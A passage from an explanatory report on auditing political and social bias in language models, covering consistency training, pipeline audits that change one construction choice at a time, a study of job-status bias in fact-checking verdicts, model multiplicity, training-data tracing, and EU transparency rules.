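The test shows that these features can change what the base model writes and that the chat version resists the same pushes, but it can't show that the connection is cut. The partisan score moved by the same amount in both versions, but this follows from the arithmetic of adding to the numbers and doesn't show how either version uses them. Tam steered only two policy features and three style features, on 12 prompts, so the chat version may handle politics through other features. Tam also cites earlier work in which pushing the same chat version along the whole partisan direction reversed its stance on some prompts, so at least some connection remains.

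A chatbot has to recognise a Republican argument to summarise it fairly, so partisan structure is not the same as slant either. But the study gives a reason not to assume that a model with balanced answers will stay balanced in untested conditions.

Tam suggests that earlier audits may have found a left lean because their quizzes forced models to choose, while Llama gave balanced answers when it could write freely. Forced choices may explain part of this, but Americans of both parties also saw a left lean in the written answers that Westwood and colleagues showed them.

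### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues also tried to reduce slant through training. They used about 1,000 prompts to train Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Half the prompts asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position was, and the model earned a reward for answering helpfully whichever side the request favoured. The other half asked the model to describe a disputed topic. For each of these topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two sample answers, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. A grader then placed Qwen's answer on a five-point scale between them, and the reward was:

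reward = points for balance × points for helpfulness

An answer at the midpoint gets 4 points for balance, an answer one step away gets 2, and an answer at either end gets 1. Each answer also gets 0, 1 or 3 points for helpfulness, and its total is the product of the two scores. A balanced, helpful answer therefore scores 12, a balanced but evasive one scores 4, and a helpful but fully slanted one scores 3.

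| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals | 4% | 0% |

The shortfall from perfect sentiment consistency fell by about half, from 79.1 to 38.5 points. Gains were also large with three other graders, though with the strictest, the trained model's sentiment consistency was only 45.2 per cent. When Phan and colleagues made the model choose between US policies, it moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on an axis where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7, so it was still closer to the Democrats.

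Instructions alone did not work as well. When the researchers gave Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent.

Phan and colleagues measured helpfulness but not factual accuracy, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. As with a politically balanced panel, the midpoint between two slanted accounts may not match the evidence. The researchers told Gemini not to include false claims in its samples, and their list of faults includes giving a fringe view equal weight. Those precautions should help, but measuring the effect would require testing the model on factual questions before and after training, including questions whose answers embarrass each side.

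In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased answers. The model scored 64.8 per cent for even-handedness, compared with 49.8 per cent for a version trained without labels and 82.0 per cent for the original model, so the labels prevented only part of the loss. The paper also reports a rise in accuracy from 51.5 to 73.8 per cent, but this came from a separate experiment in which another model checked users' one-digit sums, and it has no bearing on political facts.

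Consistency training also relies on value choices. Gemini's samples define the midpoint, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would inherit any imbalance in those samples. Their test pairs the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, and counts a model as biased if it is harsher about one than the other. People with different politics will disagree about whether the two deserve the same tone.

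### Which claims an audit can support

An audit of a model's outputs can support a claim that specifies the questions, who is asking and what the answers are compared with. For example, there is strong evidence that six models from 2024 and 2025 answered most of Pew's partisan questions more like Democrats than like Republicans when the user gave no political identity. This doesn't show that those models are left-wing in every conversation, or that their successors are. Audits can also show that one version of a chatbot treats two sides more equally than another does, if auditors use the same questions, settings and grader for both versions.

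An audit can't show why a slant exists or what the builder intended. The same slant could come from the training text, the raters or the instructions, and separating these causes requires changing one step of construction at a time. Of the three senses of neutrality, matched requests mainly test neutrality of procedure. Measuring neutrality of effect would require checking whether the answers change users' minds.

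An audit of slant cannot show that an answer is wrong. A chatbot's answer about the minimum wage may resemble one party's position, but only research on wages and employment can show whether it is wrong. If auditors publish the full answers along with the scores, readers can check the claims against that research or measure slant from a different reference point.

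## Testing one construction step at a time

In a pipeline audit, an auditor changes one part of a system's construction, keeps everything else the same and measures how the answers change. Christian and colleagues did much of one when they trained reward models from different language models on identical ratings, and so did Elbouanani and colleagues when they swapped Wikipedia for Grokipedia. A complete audit has six steps:

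1. Name the choice, such as which raters to hire.
2. List the alternatives that a competent builder could defend.
3. Build versions of the system that differ only in that choice.
4. Ask every version the same questions and measure how far the answers differ.
5. Compare this with the difference that irrelevant details cause, such as the random numbers that training starts from.
6. Publish the result together with each version's accuracy.

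The fifth step is necessary because retraining always changes a model a little. Suppose an auditor trains a chatbot five times on one group's ratings, changing only the random numbers used in training. The five versions warn about job losses in 39, 40, 41, 42 and 43 per cent of their answers about wages. Five versions trained on another group's ratings do so in 44, 45, 46, 47 and 48 per cent. The average difference is 5 points, and given the random variation, the true effect of switching raters is probably between 3 and 7 points.

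The effect is real, but whether it is material depends on a margin that the auditor should set before the test. With a margin of 10 points, the whole range from 3 to 7 falls inside it, so the auditor can report no material effect. With a margin of 2, the effect is material. With a margin of 5, the auditor needs more runs because the range includes values above and below it. Failing to detect a difference isn't enough to report no material effect, because a small test can miss a large effect. The margin is also a value choice, since people who worry more about slant will want a smaller one.

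Comparing the accuracy of the two versions helps the auditor tell whether the choice of raters is a value choice. If one group's ratings made the chatbot clearly less accurate, that would be a reason to use the other group's. If both versions are equally accurate, the evidence doesn't settle whose ratings to use, which meets the first condition for a value choice.

### Five audits on paper

| Choice | What the auditor swaps | What would count as no material effect |
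|---|---|---|
| Prior | The café owner's 50 per cent for the union organiser's 5 per cent | After the same evidence, the two probabilities differ by less than the margin |
| Filter | Reference texts with and without union and trade-association newsletters, keeping the same amount of text | Answers differ no more than between models trained on two random samples of the same filtered text |
| Rater pool | One group's ratings for another's, with the same questions, answers and number of ratings | The chatbots differ no more than two trained on random halves of one group's ratings |
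| Label source | PolitiFact's labels for a balanced panel's | Verdicts on new claims differ no more than if PolitiFact's editors had labelled the same claims twice |
| Scoring rule | The Brier score for the logarithmic score when choosing between versions | The same version wins, or the two winners' answers differ by less than the margin |

Auditing an explicit prior takes only arithmetic. If the owner and the organiser trust the source equally, their estimates differ by 57 percentage points after one report but by less than 2 after three. With a margin of 5 points, the choice of prior is material after one report but not after three, so the auditor has to say how much evidence the result is based on. A chatbot's base model is harder to audit, because two base models usually differ in training text, structure and size at once.

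When swapping one label source for another, the auditor should use only claims that both sources have labelled. Otherwise the swap also changes which claims the system learns from, and either change could cause a difference in its verdicts.

The scoring rule is the easiest step to audit if the builder uses it only to choose between finished versions, because the auditor can rescore existing forecasts. If the builder also uses the rule in training, the auditor has to retrain the system. For Ana's and Ben's flood forecasts, changing the rule changed the winner and the advice that some towns would follow, so the choice of rule had a material effect.

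### Line cooks, executives and star signs

In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki published an audit of whether post-training makes a model more likely to call a claim false when the person who posted it has a lower-status job. They attached invented social media profiles to PolitiFact claims with clear grades and asked models whether each claim was true or false. For example, the profile attached to a claim about Connecticut's slot machine revenue might belong to a line cook or to a vice-president at a logistics company.

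For each answer, they calculated the probability of "False" as a share of the total for "True" and "False". The job gap is how much higher this is for service workers and manual labourers than for accountants, executives and physicians. They measured it on a statistical scale (probit) where 0.01 equals about 0.4 percentage points when the model is undecided. The effect of post-training is then:

change = job gap after post-training − job gap in the base model

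The main test compared six model families on 1,792 claims. The profiles also varied in age, education and other details, so the researchers separated out the effect of the job statistically. Some details could have no bearing on the truth, such as the poster's star sign, favourite colour, favourite season and pet. Post-training changed the models' reactions to these too, and the researchers used the typical size of such changes, after allowing for sampling error, as a measure of drift. They counted a change in the job gap only if:

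change − 1.96 × √(standard error² + drift²) > 0

The clearest comparison is between two models built on the same base, Llama 3.1 70B. Meta's post-training changed the job gap by −0.002. An open recipe called Tülu 3 changed it by +0.021, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.007 to 0.036 after allowing for drift. The gap changed by +0.023 in OLMo-2 32B, an open model with a different base but a similar recipe. Alibaba's and Mistral's models showed no change beyond drift, and Google's Gemma failed one of the study's checks.

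Meta's version and Tülu 3 started from the same base model, so the difference between them doesn't come from the base model. But a training recipe combines many choices, including the example answers, the ratings and the training settings, and the comparison doesn't identify which of them matters. The researchers searched OLMo-2's 866,138 example conversations and found no single source that paired lower-status jobs with doubtful replies. To test this further, they would have to retrain the model with and without the suspect conversations.

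A follow-up test with OLMo-2 did show the stage at which the change appears. The test attributed each claim to four versions of the same poster who differed only in their job. The base model was slightly lenient towards lower-status posters, with a gap of −0.009. After training on example answers, the gap reversed to +0.010, and in the finished model it was +0.014. More than four fifths of the change therefore came before the model had trained on anyone's preferences between answers. In Tülu 3 70B, a little over half of the change came before that training. OLMo-2 recognised the poster's job equally well at every stage, but a lower-status job pushed the base model towards "true" and the trained model towards "false".

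The effect is below one percentage point. About 2 per cent of otherwise identical pairs of posters got different verdicts, both before and after post-training. In the base model, the differences favoured lower-status posters by a net 0.9 points, while in the trained model they nearly cancelled out. The trained model's final verdicts are therefore more even-handed, and the suspicion appears only in its probabilities. A change of 0.8 points could still affect around 8,000 in a million verdicts.

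There are other reasons for caution. OLMo-2's change fell from +0.043 in the first test to +0.033 and then +0.023 in later ones, and it almost disappeared when the job appeared on a labelled card instead of in a short biography. Tülu 3's change was larger with the card. The two models share post-training data, so they are not independent examples.

AlDahoul and Zaki also tested seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. None was more suspicious of lower-status posters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more lenient towards them, by 0.62 points on a 0–100 scale. All seven responded to a poster's record of false claims, so the profiles did affect their outputs. The companies haven't released the base models, so this output audit can't show what post-training changed.

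### Three false findings

Some of the project's early results were wrong, and AlDahoul and Zaki describe the mistakes as warnings to other auditors. One mistake came from adjusting for skill. Post-training makes models better at telling true claims from false ones, so an auditor might expect every gap to grow in proportion. The researchers therefore multiplied a small model's original gap by about 2.5 before subtracting it from the later gap. Their figures imply that the gap was roughly −0.039 before post-training and −0.028 afterwards. The plain change is +0.011, but the adjusted change is +0.069, which makes the model look strongly suspicious after post-training, although it was lenient both times. On new claims, the plain change was −0.007. They recommend reporting the plain change first.

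Training also caused drift in responses to irrelevant details. It changed one model's response to an emoji of the poster's favourite colour by as much as 0.029, more than the job effect in either Tülu 3 or OLMo-2. An auditor without several irrelevant details for comparison could easily mistake such a change for class bias.

The test can also fail without warning. Five of 11 combinations of model family and size failed a basic check but still produced numbers that looked like results. Some could hardly distinguish true claims from false ones. Others didn't reliably treat a poster with a record of false claims as less credible, and one put at most 3 per cent of its probability on the words "True" and "False". An auditor should run such checks on every model before the test, and settle the analysis before seeing the data.

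### Equally accurate models that disagree

If two versions of a system are equally accurate but behave differently, they show what researchers call model multiplicity. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, define it with two tolerances. Using accuracy as the measure of performance, models A and B count as equally good if:

|accuracy of A − accuracy of B| ≤ first tolerance

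Two systems whose accuracy is equal within one tolerance show multiplicity if they differ by more than a second tolerance on something else that matters, such as how often they rule against one party. For example, two fact-checkers that each get 90 of 100 true-or-false claims right may disagree on as many as 20, because the ten mistakes each makes can fall on different claims. One might make all its mistakes on claims about Democrats and the other on claims about Republicans.

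Ganesh and colleagues distinguish intentional, conventional and arbitrary choices. Builders make intentional choices for their known effects and conventional ones out of habit or convenience. The choice of a random seed is arbitrary. Most real choices are a mixture of these kinds. Auditors should look hardest at conventional choices, because builders may not have considered the alternatives. Arbitrary choices are useful for measuring random variation.

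In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose that builders of high-risk systems retrain their models with varied settings and report how much equally accurate versions disagree about each person. They argue that this would help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires information about accuracy for specific people as well as overall. An auditor of chatbots could apply the same test to each question. If equally accurate versions disagree about whether a wage rise costs jobs, a user has little reason to rely on the one the company happened to release.

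Changing one choice at a time can miss effects that depend on two choices together. Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, runs every combination of the listed alternatives. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied it to programs that use US census data to predict who has public health insurance. Nine design decisions with two to five options each gave 61,440 combinations. The researchers scored each program's unfairness from 0 to 1 by how much its error rates differed between racial groups, and the scores covered the whole range.

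The method of splitting the data into training and test sets explained 37.5 per cent of the variation in these scores. The cut-off for predicting that someone had coverage explained only 8.1 per cent by itself, but its interaction with the split explained another 31.3 per cent. One cut-off gave the least fair programs with one kind of split and the fairest, on average, with the others. Someone who tested cut-offs with just one kind of split could have drawn the opposite conclusion from someone who used another.

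A random 1 per cent of the combinations was enough to identify the most important decisions, though not to rank the minor ones. Sampling is less useful for language models. Five choices with three options each make 243 combinations, or 1,215 models if each combination is trained from five random starts. One per cent of those is about 12 models, which is probably too few to separate the effects, and training even 12 large models would be extremely expensive.

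Simson and colleagues also scored the fairness of each finished program in 28 ways, for instance by leaving out small racial groups or testing only people in Los Angeles. For about 95 per cent of the programs, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. A builder who tried all 28 ways and published the best score could make a discriminatory program look fair.

AI agents have made it much cheaper to rerun a statistical analysis in many ways. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had one agent list the choices behind a published paper and another discard the invalid options before anyone saw a result. Other agents then ran the remaining analyses and checked the work. This took hours and cost tens of dollars per paper. Across ten papers, the share of valid analyses that upheld the main conclusion ranged from 0 to 78 per cent.

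These agents reran analyses of existing data, which costs far less than retraining a chatbot. They could still help list alternatives and analyse an audit's results, but they make choices of their own. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI analysts the same data and hypothesis but different instructions. Analysts told to look for support backed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those told it was implausible. Another AI had screened the analyses for validity, but the difference remained.

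### Tracing answers to documents

Tracing a model's answers to its training text is another way to avoid retraining. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds exact matches between an OLMo model's answer and its 4.6 trillion tokens of training text. The text is indexed in advance, so a search takes about 4.5 seconds. A user could check whether a sentence about wages also appears in an employers' leaflet. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the matching text caused the answer. The model may have learned the idea from other pages that word it differently.

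Other methods estimate a document's influence from how it adjusts the model's internal numbers during training. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, used such methods to study 125 edits that animal-welfare campaigners had made to Wikipedia. They trained a small Llama model further on 118 passages from the edits and 118 other Wikipedia passages, then estimated how much removing each passage would have worsened the model's predictions on questions about animal welfare. In each of five runs with different training orders, the ten most influential passages all came from the campaigners' edits. On other questions about the same companies and organisations, four to six of the top ten did, about as many as chance would produce.

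The experiment by Brazilek and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the campaign measurably shapes how language models handle animal welfare. The edits made up half of the added training text, but they are a tiny part of a commercial model's training data. The comparison passages weren't about animal welfare, so any text on the subject might have had the same effect. The study also measured how well the model predicted text, not how it would respond to a user.

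Tracing methods can give conflicting results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. An auditor should therefore choose the method in advance or report results from several.

### Who lists the alternatives

An audit can test only the alternatives on its list. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their AI analysts' work fell outside a fixed list of options, and that in one case a missing decision changed the conclusion. AI agents may not fill these gaps, because Gao and Xiao found that their agents explored a narrower range of options than human teams. The choices behind a chatbot's answer are even harder to list. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) aims to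 show users how different framings and assumptions would change an answer, but says it is unclear even what kinds of decisions to include.

Values also affect which options go on the list. Someone who audits a rater pool by comparing liberals in Boston with liberals in Seattle will probably find little effect. Adding evangelical Christians in Alabama or Muslims in Jakarta might reveal a large one. But if the list includes people who want every answer to praise their leader, almost any system will look sensitive to the choice of raters. Bertran and colleagues call defining "reasonable" options a persistent challenge for this kind of research. Gao and Xiao's validity check can be used to rule out a bad statistical method, but whether union newsletters belong among the reference texts for a filter can't be settled by a statistical rule.

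The auditor could ask people with opposing views to propose alternatives, then publish the list before running any tests. The café owner might add trade-association newsletters, and the organiser might add strike reports. Someone would still have to decide whom to ask, but readers could see which alternatives were missing.

### What outsiders can check

AlDahoul and Zaki needed only about 30 hours on a fast graphics chip, because other people had already trained the models and released versions from before and after post-training. Auditors who have to train their own models may have to use small ones, which may not behave like large ones. In OLMo-2, the job effect appeared in the version with 32 billion parameters but not in the one with 7 billion.

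An outsider's options depend on what the developer releases, and each row of this table adds to the one above:

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Access to the finished chatbot | Run output audits with controls such as star signs |
| The finished model's internal numbers ("open weights") | Study its inner workings and train copies on different text |
| The base model and versions saved between stages | Find the stage at which a slant appears |
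| The training text, ratings and code | Trace answers to documents, and retrain with one choice changed |

Most commercial chatbots are in the first row, while OLMo-2 is in the last. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that a company will disclose the rest of how it was built. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that companies with open-weight models disclose more on average, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta still rank in the bottom half. Companies remain especially secretive about training data. They have some legitimate reasons for withholding it, including competition and personal information in the text, though IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall.

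The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. The much smaller teams behind the open models Apertus and SmolLM had published summaries that met the standard. An auditor can learn from a summary which choices to ask about, but not what would have happened if the developer had chosen differently.

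Regulators can now get more information than the public can. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In the United States, the OMB memo lets agencies ask about training and filters before they buy a model.

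Documents may describe what a company did without mentioning what else it could have done. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers don't have to say which parts of their process were choices, such as what counts as a conclusive test of safety or when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public classification of these choices that would make them visible without telling companies which option to take. If the classification also covered filters, raters and labels, it would give auditors much of the first step of a pipeline audit.

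Companies could test some of the remaining steps without revealing their training text. They already train small models to compare filters. They could ask these models about wages, religion and abortion, and publish the answers next to the benchmark scores.
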